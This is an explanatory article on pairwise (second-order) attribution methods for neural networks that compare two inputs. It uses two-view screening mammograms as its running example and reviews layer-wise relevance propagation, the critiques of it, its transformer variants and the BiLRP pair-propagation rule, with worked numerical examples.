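# Joint explanations of predictions made from several views

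## What is a joint explanation, and what can a single heatmap not show?

A joint explanation accounts for the output of a trained neural network that takes two related inputs, such as two X-ray images of the same breast. It divides the output among pairs of features, one from each input. A feature is any part of an input that can be given a score, such as a pixel, an image region or a word. Most explanation methods divide the output among single features and display the result as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on one image. Researchers developed joint explanations for networks that compare their inputs, because heatmaps can show which parts of each image mattered but not which part of one image was paired with which part of the other.

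For this purpose, a trained network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel, and returns a score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats the score as the amount of evidence for something, such as a medical condition, and a decision follows when the score passes a threshold. An attribution splits the score into contributions from the input features, giving each feature a number that is positive if it raised the score and negative if it lowered it. In many methods, these numbers add up exactly to the score. Colouring each pixel by its number produces a heatmap. The numbers can be computed in several ways. One method deletes features and records how far the score falls. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the score back through the network layer by layer to the input.

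*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) calls an attribution to single features first-order and an attribution to pairs second-order. Its example is the sentence "That was not bad", whose sentiment is positive. LRP gave high relevance to both "not" and "bad". But each word had low relevance when measured in the absence of the other, while the combination had high relevance. This is an interaction, a part of the output that depends on two features together and not on either alone. Both words are in the same input, whereas a joint explanation covers interactions between features in different inputs and gives each such pair a number, called a pair score.

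### Two views of one breast

A view is one of several inputs that show the same subject. Screening mammography is a good example because the people who read the images already cross-check them. Screening programmes in most of Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand use two standard views of each breast, according to Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*. In the craniocaudal (CC) view, X-rays travel straight down through the breast from above. In the mediolateral oblique (MLO) view, they cross it from the side at an angle of about 45 degrees. Having both helps because the CC view lets a radiologist see behind tissue that might hide a lesion on the MLO view, as *Automated Assessment of Breast Positioning Quality in Screening Mammography* notes.

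Each image flattens a three-dimensional breast onto a plane. As Du, Chen and Dvornek (2025) describe in *Geometry-Guided Local Alignment for Multi-View Visual Language Pre-Training in Mammography*, a spot on the CC image could therefore lie anywhere along a vertical tube through the breast. The MLO image, taken from a different angle, is needed to narrow down the position. The two images share one coordinate, the depth from the nipple back towards the chest wall, so a real lump should appear at roughly the same depth in both, allowing for some misalignment.

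Radiologists compare the two images for this reason. *M&M* (Truong Vu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that a finding may look innocuous in one view and suspicious in the other. Radiologists' standard terms also reflect this comparison. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines a mass as something that occupies space and is visible either in two projections or on consecutive slices of a tomosynthesis scan (a newer technique that images the breast in layers). A patch of dense tissue that appears in only one projection is called an "asymmetry", and is often just normal structures overlapping. The older rule required two views for every mass, but the College's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) relaxes it for tomosynthesis, where a single projection may now be enough.

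A match between views is evidence, but the lack of one does not rule out cancer. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which 9–38% of breast cancers appeared in only one view, and warns that readers often dismiss such findings as normal tissue.

### Two models with the same heatmap

Suppose a very small model receives four numbers. The features a1 and a2 record whether the CC image has a dense spot near the nipple (a1) or near the chest wall (a2). The features b1 and b2 record the same for the MLO image. A value of 1 means that the spot is there and 0 that it is not. Now take two ways of scoring them:

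- Model A computes a1·b1 + a2·b2.
- Model B computes a1·b2 + a2·b1.

Model A counts spots that appear at the same depth in both views, as a radiologist would. Model B counts spots at different depths, even though one lump cannot be near the nipple in one image and near the chest wall in the other.

When a breast has all four spots, every feature equals 1 and both models output 2. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, splits this 2 fairly among the four features to produce a heatmap. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when a given feature is added. Features not yet added count as zero. In model A, adding a1 raises the score by 1 if b1 is already there and by nothing otherwise. Since b1 comes before a1 in half of all orders, a1 receives 0.5. In model B, a1 is paired with b2 instead, so it also receives 0.5 by the same reasoning.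 Every other feature gets 0.5 in both models too, so the heatmaps are identical.

Deleting one feature at a time fails in the same way as the Shapley value, because it lowers the score by 1 in every case for either model. Model B is model A with the names b1 and b2 exchanged, and these two features play the same role in model A. Any first-order method that doesn't depend on the features' names must therefore return the same heatmap for both models.

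Pair scores come apart at once. To measure the interaction of a1 and b1, take the full score, subtract the score without a1, subtract the score without b1, and add back the score without either. For model A this gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. For model B it gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Doing the same for the other pairs fills in a small matrix for each model, laid out here as a list:

| Explanation | Model A | Model B |
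|---|---|---|
| Heatmap: a1, a2, b1, b2 | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Pair score: a1 with b1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair score: a1 with b2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pair score: a2 with b1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pair score: a2 with b2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of pair scores | 2 | 2 |

The difference between the two models matters for other patients. If a patient's only spots are a1 and b1, one in each view and at the same depth, model A outputs 1 and model B outputs 0. Approving model B because of its heatmap would therefore mean approving a model that fails on the most ordinary kind of lump.

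### What the pair matrix adds, and what it costs

The matrix contains the heatmap and also shows which feature in one view went with which feature in the other. If each member of a pair gets half of the pair's score, either matrix above reduces to 0.5 for every feature. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) gives a general version of this property, in which summing second-order scores recovers the first-order ones. The matrix can't be recovered from the heatmap, because a heatmap fixes only the matrix's row and column totals, and many matrices share the same totals. For example, a third model, (a1 + a2)·(b1 + b2)/2, pairs every feature in one view with every feature in the other. It also outputs 2 on the example and gives 0.5 to each feature, but its pair score is 0.5 in all four cells.

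This limit applies only to a single heatmap. Someone with access to the model could delete b1, recompute the heatmap, and find that a1 drops to zero in model A and a2 drops to zero in model B. Pair scores are a systematic way to run this check for every pair.

For two inputs with n and m features, separate heatmaps need n + m numbers, while a pair matrix needs n × m. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, a pairwise extension of LRP, and used photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. Each photograph has 16,384 pixels, so two of them have about 268 million pixel pairs. Pooling the scores over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels reduced the count to 65,536. Mammograms are far larger. Truong Vu and colleagues feed their network images of up to 2,560 by 3,328 pixels, and two of those would have some 73 trillion pixel pairs. That is too many for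 anyone to read, so practical joint explanations work with coarse regions. Du and colleagues used 81 regions per view to align the two views, which would give a matrix of 6,561 entries.

Even a few thousand scores need some kind of display. The usual one, described in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), draws lines between the two images, weighted by pair score. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) let the viewer select a region in one input and then colour the other input by its pair scores with that selection. For a mammogram, this would mean clicking on a spot in the CC view and seeing what it matched in the MLO view. Each such picture is still a heatmap, but it shows only the scores for the selected region.

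### Dual encoders and fusion models

How much of an output the pair scores can account for depends on where the network brings its two inputs together.

A dual encoder turns each input separately into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and only then combines the two lists into a score by taking their dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Models A and B are dual encoders of the simplest possible kind. Moeller and colleagues observe that every term in such a score multiplies something from one input by something from the other, so the prediction depends on interactions and not on individual features. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, conclude that first-order methods "do not suffice" for models of this type. The pair scores that Moeller and colleagues compute add up to the output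 only if an uninformative reference input, such as a black image, scores about zero against everything; otherwise, some of the score belongs to one input alone.

Du and colleagues train a dual encoder for mammography to give high similarity scores to CC and MLO embeddings of the same breast and low scores to embeddings from different patients. *MV-MLM* (2025) uses a similar objective. But a similarity score is not a diagnosis, and Models A and B both output 0 for a spot that appears in only one view. According to the figures that Chotai and colleagues cite, a fair share of cancers appear in only one view.

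Most diagnostic networks are fusion models, which merge the features of several views before making a final prediction. These models differ greatly in how much the views interact. Late fusion by averaging is at one extreme, since the network makes a separate prediction for each view and takes the mean. *Multi-View Hypercomplex Learning for Breast Cancer Screening* (2022) notes that late fusion ignores local interactions between the views. Every cross-view pair score in a plain average is therefore zero, and two ordinary heatmaps, one for each view, leave nothing out.

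*Token-Based Dual-view Fusion and Adaptation of Large Vision Models* (Ghayouri Pirsoltan, Babakordi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes a less obvious case. Its first training stage concatenates the CC and MLO embeddings and passes them to a linear classifier. The classifier only weights and adds its inputs, so the score for each class is a CC part plus an MLO part, with no interaction between the views, even though the model appears to fuse them. The second stage adds cross-attention, which lets the features of one view draw on those of the other partway through the network. The views then interact, and the effects of their interaction are mixed with the effects of each view alone.

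Whether a model keeps its encoders independent or connects them with cross-attention determines which explanation methods apply. One step in the derivation by Moeller and colleagues requires strictly independent encoders, so it fails under cross-attention. BiLRP is similarly restricted because it starts from a dot product. Explaining a network with cross-attention requires methods that assume less about its structure, such as masking features separately and together. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) does this for a shortlist of candidate pairs to keep the computation manageable. A complete explanation of such a model must also list single-feature contributions, because the pair scores no longer add up to the whole output.

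The same network can have one output that needs a joint explanation and another that does not. Du and colleagues train their network to match CC with MLO images, but to predict a category on BI-RADS, the radiologists' scale of suspicion, from both views, they average two single-view predictions. A joint explanation of the similarity score could show which CC regions match which MLO regions. It would not explain the predicted category, because the average contains no cross-view pairs.

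### Description, causes and usefulness

Researchers make three separate claims for joint explanations, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

The most modest claim is that pair scores describe the model better than a heatmap does. Models A and B prove this in principle, since correct pair scores distinguish the two models and correct heatmaps don't. In a deep network, though, nobody can read the correct pair scores from a formula, so a method could produce a plausible matrix that has little to do with what the model computes. Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and the model's computation, and researchers have to test it separately for each method.

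The stronger claim that pair scores reveal causes requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one variable while the others stay fixed. Setting b1 to zero in a formula does this exactly. Blacking out part of a mammogram is harder to interpret, because the result doesn't look like a real breast and the network may react to the black patch itself. Even an accurate pair score describes only the model, and what causes the model's score may differ from what causes the disease.

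Another claim is that joint explanations help the people who use them. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) cites user studies by Liang and colleagues as showing that people need to see pairwise interactions to understand complex models that combine images and text. Measuring faithfulness cannot test this claim, because a faithful explanation may still be hard for a human to understand, as Samek and colleagues point out. A busy radiologist could easily find 6,561 correct numbers less useful than one rough heatmap. Samek and colleagues describe a direct test, which measures how much better people perform a task with the explanation than without it. They add that such tests are hard to set up and that the field has mostly relied on general criteria such as faithfulness instead.

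## How does relevance propagation explain one prediction, and how firm is its theory?

Because BiLRP builds on LRP, any weakness in the LRP rules can carry over to the pair scores. Bach and colleagues proposed LRP in 2015 for image classifiers. Later that year, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) gave some of its rules a mathematical justification. LRP remains popular, but critics have found serious problems with the justification.

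### From the output back to the pixels

In a typical image network, each neuron multiplies the activations of the neurons in the layer below by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Such a neuron is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The activation of neuron k is aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ), where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the layer below, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, and bₖ is the bias.

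LRP first runs an ordinary forward pass and stores every activation. It then works backward, starting with the output neuron, whose relevance it sets equal to the neuron's score. LRP divides that relevance among the neurons that feed the output neuron, based on how much each contributed. The relevance of each neuron in the lower layer is the sum of the shares it receives from above, and LRP divides it in the same way. The procedure ends at the pixels, whose relevances form the heatmap.

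If the shares leaving each neuron add up to that neuron's relevance, every layer has the same total relevance, and the relevances of the pixels add up to the output score. This property is called conservation. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares it to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction must also flow out. Conservation gives a region's relevance a clear meaning, since it is the sum over the region's pixels. Conservation is exact only in a network without biases, because a bias affects the activation but belongs to no input.

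Many different divisions conserve the total, so LRP also needs a rule for choosing the shares. Write zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ for the sum of the contributions to neuron k. Three common rules give neuron j the following share of the relevance Rₖ:

- LRP-0: (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ
- LRP-ε (epsilon): (aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε)) · Rₖ, where ε is a small number with the same sign as zₖ
- LRP-γ (gamma): (aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)) · Rₖ, where w⁺ equals w if w is positive and zero otherwise

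Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and no bias, and the two neurons below it have activations (2, 1) and weights (1, −1). Their contributions are 2 and −1, which add up to 1. LRP-0 assigns them relevances of (2, −1), where the second is negative because that neuron pushed the activation down. LRP-γ with γ = 1 doubles the positive weight and leaves the negative one unchanged, so the contributions become 4 and −1, which add up to 3. The relevances are then (4/3, −1/3), which still add up to 1 but are less extreme. LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 gives relevances of about (1.82, −0.91), which add up to only 0.91 because this rule absorbs some of the relevance.

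LRP-0 becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If the second activation is 1.9 instead of 1, the sum falls to 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 20 and −19. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) attribute their poor LRP-0 heatmaps to dividing by such small sums, both for a small classifier of handwritten digits and for VGG-16, a standard image network. Their version avoids nearly all of these divisions and has no parameters to tune, but it conserves relevance only up to a multiplicative factor.

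Another rule, called z⁺, ignores negative contributions and gives (1, 0) in the example. The gamma rule approaches z⁺ as γ grows. z⁺ is also the case α = 1, β = 0 of the αβ-rule, which divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Montavon and colleagues recommended z⁺ as the default for hidden layers, but users of LRP now often mix rules. Samek and colleagues, for example, consider the gamma rule well suited to the lower layers of an image network and LRP-0 or epsilon better for other layers. Two papers that report "LRP heatmaps" may therefore have used rules with different properties, which matters for the objections below.

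### Deep Taylor decomposition

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point from its value and slopes there. To explain a score f(x), one can expand around a root point x̃, an input where the score is zero. The score is then approximately the sum over all features of the slope at the root times xᵢ − x̃ᵢ, and each term can serve as the relevance of one feature.

This works poorly on a whole deep network. The slopes vary sharply from one input to the next, and the nearest root may be an image that looks the same as the original but that the network misclassifies. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one layer at a time. It treats the relevance of neuron k as a function of the activations in the layer below and searches for a root of that function.

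The method keeps the function simple by assuming that Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where cₖ is positive and constant. The relevance then behaves like a rescaled ReLU neuron, whose roots are easy to find. Montavon and colleagues argue that cₖ is close to constant because it depends on any single activation only indirectly, through two nested sums. Their derivation of z⁺ also requires the biases to be zero or negative, and they advise enforcing this constraint during training.

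In the example with activations (2, 1), let cₖ = 1. The relevance function is then max(0, a₁ − a₂). Its slope is 1 for the first activation and −1 for the second, and it reaches zero wherever a₁ = a₂. The z⁺ rule follows from lowering only the first activation, which leads from (2, 1) to the root (1, 1). The first activation has moved by 1 and the second has not moved, so the relevances are (1, 0). Other roots lead to other rules:

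| Rule | Root point | Relevances |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | (2/3, 2/3) | (4/3, −1/3) |
| z⁺ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| w² | (3/2, 3/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The w² rule, which the theory derives for inputs that can take any real value, uses the nearest root. Here it gives half of the credit to the activation that lowered the neuron's output. Montavon and colleagues choose among roots partly by checking that the root is a possible input to the layer, which for ReLU activations means having no negative values. All four roots in the table pass this test, and each explanation adds up to 1, but the explanations differ on whether the second activation gets positive, negative or no credit.

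### What the theory leaves open

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, based a formal objection on this freedom. A ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions, within which its slopes do not change. The first-order expansion is exact only if the root and the input are in the same region. They proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a valid root can lie. This undercuts one of the main reasons for using the layer-by-layer approach, since the regions of a deep network can be tiny.

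Two of their other proofs leave the theory with a dilemma. In the first case, the root stays constant when the input changes slightly, and deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the slope of the whole network times the input's distance from the root. With a root at zero, this is gradient × input, one of the simplest attribution methods, which multiplies each feature by the network's slope for that feature. Earlier researchers had shown that LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks. This equivalence is a problem because the layered theory was supposed to improve on these noisy slopes.

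When the root moves with the input, as it does under the z⁺ and gamma rules, the formula gains a term for this movement. The theory puts no limit on this term. One could justify any heatmap by choosing suitable roots.

Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the standard rules choose valid roots, using 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with ten inputs and random weights. The theory requires every root to have the same slopes as the input, but only 38.7% did under the gamma rule with γ = 1. At 13.85% of the roots, the network's output was the same as at the input, so moving away from the root could not account for the score. LRP-0, w² and z⁺ also fell short of the required 100%. One counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, but these percentages come from a tiny untrained network, so they are weak evidence of how often the rules fail in a trained one.

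The objection applies to every rule justified by deep Taylor decomposition, including gamma and z⁺, but it doesn't show that their heatmaps are wrong. Samek and colleagues had already described LRP in a way that needs no root points. If relevance is written as an activation times a factor, the gamma rule passes the factors down much as ordinary differentiation passes down gradients, but with some smoothing and a preference for positive weights. This plausibly explains why the heatmaps look cleaner than raw gradients. However, it makes LRP a heuristic, so trust in it has to come from tests.

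### Heatmaps that ignore the upper layers

In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf raised a more damaging problem. They found that several methods, including z⁺, produce almost the same heatmap whatever the upper layers of the network compute.

For example, suppose that the top layer has one neuron for "malignant" and one for "benign", and that in every layer 60% of a neuron's relevance goes to the neuron directly below it and 40% to that neuron's neighbour. An explanation of "malignant" starts with relevances (1, 0), which become (0.6, 0.4) one layer down. An explanation of "benign" starts with (0, 1), which becomes (0.4, 0.6). After three layers, they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so the heatmaps for opposite diagnoses would look almost identical.

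The same thing happens in a real network under the z⁺ rule because no share is negative. Each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix of non-negative numbers, and the product of many such matrices quickly approaches a matrix of rank 1. Multiplying by a rank-1 matrix gives the same pattern whatever the starting relevances, and only its strength can vary. Scaling the heatmap for display removes that difference too.

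Negative shares can prevent this. If every layer in the example used shares of 2 and −1, the two explanations after three layers would be (14, −13) and (−13, 14). The starting point of each would still be obvious, but the values would be much larger in magnitude than the original relevance of 1. The z⁺ rule thus fails by averaging away the differences between explanations, while LRP-0 fails by amplifying them.

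The problem affects z⁺ and the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, even though the latter allows some negative relevance. It does not affect LRP-0. Mixing rules only partly helps. Sixt and Landgraf discuss a mixture that uses LRP-0 in the top layers and z⁺ in the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. Its heatmaps change when the user asks about a different class. But if the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the layers above it can only brighten or darken the cells of an 8 by 8 grid, and the fine pattern inside each cell stays the same. Differences between large regions may therefore carry information about the decision even where the fine detail does not.

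Arras and colleagues offered a counterexample in 2022. They tested z⁺ on questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, where the correct objects to highlight are known, and found that it highlighted them well. They suggested that the problem might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. When they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", the heatmap did not visibly change, but it did change when they asked a different question. A heatmap can evidently highlight the right object without explaining the answer. They attribute this to the network merging the question with the image features early, which lets information about the question reach the heatmap without passing through the upper layers.

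### Randomisation tests and the reply

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for any attribution method. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output layer, and checks whether the heatmap changes. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its heatmaps with those of the original. If the heatmap for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained the relation between scan and diagnosis.

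Plain gradients passed the test, while guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back, failed. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP's z⁺ or gamma rules, although their results are often cited against LRP. Their findings bear on LRP only through gradient × input, which is equivalent to the epsilon rule in ReLU networks without biases. With gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, because multiplying by the input keeps the image visible in the heatmap. But the signs of the scores lost their correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, which anyone judging by eye or by absolute values would miss.

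In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended LRP, which several of them had helped to develop. They accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when those weights are randomized. Under the usual measure of heatmap similarity, pure noise ranks best because two noisy images never resemble each other, and this gives noisy gradients an advantage.

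They also argue that randomising the upper layers should not change the whole heatmap. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it, so a faithful heatmap must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, regions such as grass and water remained irrelevant. In ResNet-34, where shortcuts carry activations past some layers, randomising a layer left the output scores clearly correlated with the original ones.

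Binder and colleagues prefer to test faithfulness by covering the most relevant parts of the image with blurred patches and recording how the score falls. Several LRP variants clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, a method that averages slopes along a path from a reference input. Guided backpropagation also did well, which is a reason not to rely on either test alone. Samek and colleagues ran a similar test that removes pixels in order of relevance. LRP did much better than a random ordering, though it did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, whose structure suits it less well. On VGG-16, LRP produced 204 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for covering patches one at a time.

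The results of randomisation tests also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. A poor result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence against a method.

None of this answers the criticism of z⁺. The argument in *When Explanations Lie* concerns the matrices themselves and does not depend on how anyone measures similarity. In the test with "sphere" and "cube", Sixt and Landgraf kept every weight the same and changed only the answer to be explained. Shared lower layers could explain some resemblance between the two heatmaps, but hardly why they did not visibly differ. The reply is more convincing for the rules that Binder and colleagues used in their VGG-16 experiment, where γ fell from 1 in the lower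 convolutional layers to 0.01 in the upper ones and they used LRP-0 at the top of the network.

Two recent papers reinterpret the failures. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), methods with modified backward rules show which information from the input a network uses, and do not score the inputs. If so, their heatmaps may be good for locating evidence, but the numbers would not be shares of the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that researchers leave unstated, and lists modified backward rules as one such choice. For LRP, stating these choices would at least mean naming the rule used in every layer.

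### Why transformers needed new rules

The rules above were designed for layers whose weights are fixed after training. If a neuron's contribution is aⱼwⱼₖ, all the credit can go to the activation aⱼ, because the weight is the same for every input. In transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image models, some weights vary with the input.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well they match. A function called softmax turns these dot products into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The attention layer then multiplies each value by its weight and outputs the sum. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so relevance propagation needs a rule for dividing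 a product's relevance among its factors.

Early versions avoided parts of the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the importance of attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, and stopped the backward pass there instead of continuing to the words. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the early implementations also applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the ordinary layers between them.

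AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the result, 2, has relevance 2. CP-LRP gives all of that relevance to the value, while AttnLRP gives 1 to each factor. AttnLRP then passes the weight's share back through softmax, using a first-order Taylor expansion, and divides it again between the query and the key. The argument for this is that CP-LRP leaves out how the network arrived at its attention weights, which may be the most important part of the computation.

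Equal splitting can give different explanations for the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the function x₁·x₂·x₃, which outputs 24 for inputs 2, 3 and 4. If a network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, then the result by x₃, equal splitting gives the inputs relevances of (6, 6, 12). If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the relevances are (12, 6, 6). AttnLRP therefore breaks implementation invariance, the principle that identical functions should have identical explanations. Researchers already knew that LRP could break this principle in ReLU layers, and this proof extends the problem to products.

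You and colleagues use leave-one-out, which deletes one feature at a time, as their benchmark. It gives each of the three inputs a score of 24 under both orderings. These scores add up to 72, three times the output, so they don't divide the output among the inputs. Leave-one-out is a reasonable check on how features are ranked, but a poor guide to how large each share should be.

In a small attention model without softmax, trained on images of digits, the order of multiplication did affect the relevances. Softmax prevents such reordering in a standard transformer, so the result suggests a possible problem for standard attention but doesn't prove one. You et al. compared the two methods on BERT, a language model, using film reviews. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. CP-LRP's treatment of attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers, while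 AttnLRP's splitting could be more useful in the earlier ones. They suspect that AttnLRP agreed less well because of its softmax step, which uses a Taylor expansion. Such an expansion describes small changes, and removing a word is a large one.

AttnLRP instead does better on tests that insert or delete many features in order of relevance. The ranking therefore depends on whether the test removes features one at a time or cumulatively, and neither result shows which method is more faithful for a medical model.

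Other recent work extends LRP without resolving this disagreement. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP has lacked positional attribution, which matters because a transformer's output depends on each token's position as well as its content. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which runs on the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients, so researchers don't have to rewrite LRP layer by layer for each new architecture. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a forecasting model's relevances in a single backward pass, as the input times a modified gradient. This shows how close LRP for transformers remains to the gradient methods it was meant to improve on.

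The problem with products matters for joint explanations because a dual encoder's last step is the dot product of its two embeddings. An explanation that scores single features has to divide each product between the two inputs, whereas a second-order explanation can assign it to the pair.

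## How is relevance assigned to pairs of features from two inputs?

BiLRP passes a dual encoder's similarity score back to pairs of features, one from each input. Eberle and colleagues designed it for models in which the same network encodes both inputs. Their derivation starts from an encoder simple enough that multiplying out the similarity score gives the exact score for each pair.

### The linear case

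Suppose that the encoder only multiplies its input by a matrix W. The similarity y of two inputs x and x′ is then the dot product of Wx and Wx′. Multiplying this out gives one term for each pair of features:

y = Σᵢᵢ′ (wᵢ · wᵢ′) xᵢ x′ᵢ′

Here wᵢ is column i of W, which holds the weights from feature i to every entry of the embedding. Each term contains exactly one feature from each input, so it can serve as the score of that pair, and the decomposition has no remainder.

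For example, let W have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let x = (1, 2) and x′ = (2, 1). The embeddings are (3, 2) and (3, 1), and the similarity is 3·3 + 2·1 = 11. The columns of W are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The dot product of the first column with itself is 1, that of the two columns with each other is also 1, and that of the second with itself is 2. Multiplying these by the feature values gives the pair scores:

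| | x′₁ = 2 | x′₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1·1·2 = 2 | 1·1·1 = 1 |
| x₂ = 2 | 1·2·2 = 4 | 2·2·1 = 4 |

The four scores add up to 11, which is the similarity with every feature present. The score of 2 in the top left cell can also be calculated by deleting features. The similarity is 8 without x₁, 5 without x′₁ and 4 without either, and 11 − 8 − 5 + 4 = 2. The two calculations agree because the similarity is linear in each input. They can disagree in a deep network, which also has no single W to multiply by the inputs.

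### Hessian × Product

Hessian × Product is the simplest extension of the linear case to deep encoders. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives. The entry for features i and i′ measures how much the slope of the score in feature i changes when feature i′ changes. The method multiplies this entry by the two feature values, xᵢ and x′ᵢ′, to get the pair score. In the example above, the Hessian entries are the dot products 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the method reproduces the example's table.

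For deeper networks, the method requires that scaling an input by any positive factor scales its embedding by the same factor. ReLU networks without biases have this property, called positive homogeneity. Eberle and colleagues apply a Taylor expansion around a reference point that is a tiny multiple of the actual inputs. The score there is practically zero, and so are the first-order terms, because each contains the other input's near-zero embedding. Only the pair terms remain, and they add up exactly to the score.

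This expansion avoids one of the problems that Sixt and Landgraf found in deep Taylor decomposition. Shrinking an input towards zero does not switch any neuron of a bias-free ReLU network on or off, so the network always has the same slopes at the reference point as at the input.

Hessian × Product produces noisy explanations. It gives the same result as running gradient × input for every entry of both embeddings and multiplying the results together, so it is affected by the erratic gradients of deep networks, which become larger and less informative with every added layer. Eberle and colleagues use it as a baseline for BiLRP. Integrated Hessians, a more general way of scoring pairs from second derivatives, reduces to Hessian × Product for these models.

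### Passing relevance between pairs of neurons

BiLRP replaces the single expansion with one per layer, starting at the embeddings. The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two embeddings, so each matching pair starts with its product as its relevance. In the example, the pair of first entries starts with 9, the pair of second entries with 2, and the mismatched pairs with 0.

Now take a pair of neurons, k in the first input's copy of the network and k′ in the second's, with relevance Rₖₖ′. BiLRP treats this relevance as aₖaₖ′cₖₖ′, the product of the two activations and a constant. It looks for a root by lowering the activations in the layer below until both neurons are on the point of switching off. Every first-order term contains the activation of one of these two neurons, so all of those terms vanish. The remaining terms give the propagation rule:

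Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ [aⱼρ(wⱼₖ) / zₖ] · [aⱼ′ρ(wⱼ′ₖ′) / zₖ′] · Rₖₖ′

Here ρ(w) = w + γw⁺, and zₖ is the sum of aⱼρ(wⱼₖ) over all neurons j. Each bracket is the share that the LRP-γ rule would assign for one input. A pair of neurons receives relevance under three conditions:

- Both neurons are active.
- Some pair of neurons in the layer above reacts to them jointly.
- That pair in the layer above is itself relevant.

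The first condition means that a striking spot in one mammogram gets no pair score unless something in the other mammogram is active too.

A positive pair score means that the two features pushed the neuron's activation in the same direction, which may be down. For example, if both inputs produce the earlier neuron with activations (2, 1) below it and weights (1, −1), and the pair has relevance 1, then with γ = 0 the shares are (2, −1) for each input and the four pair scores are 4, −2, −2 and 1. The last score is positive even though both features lowered the neuron's activation.

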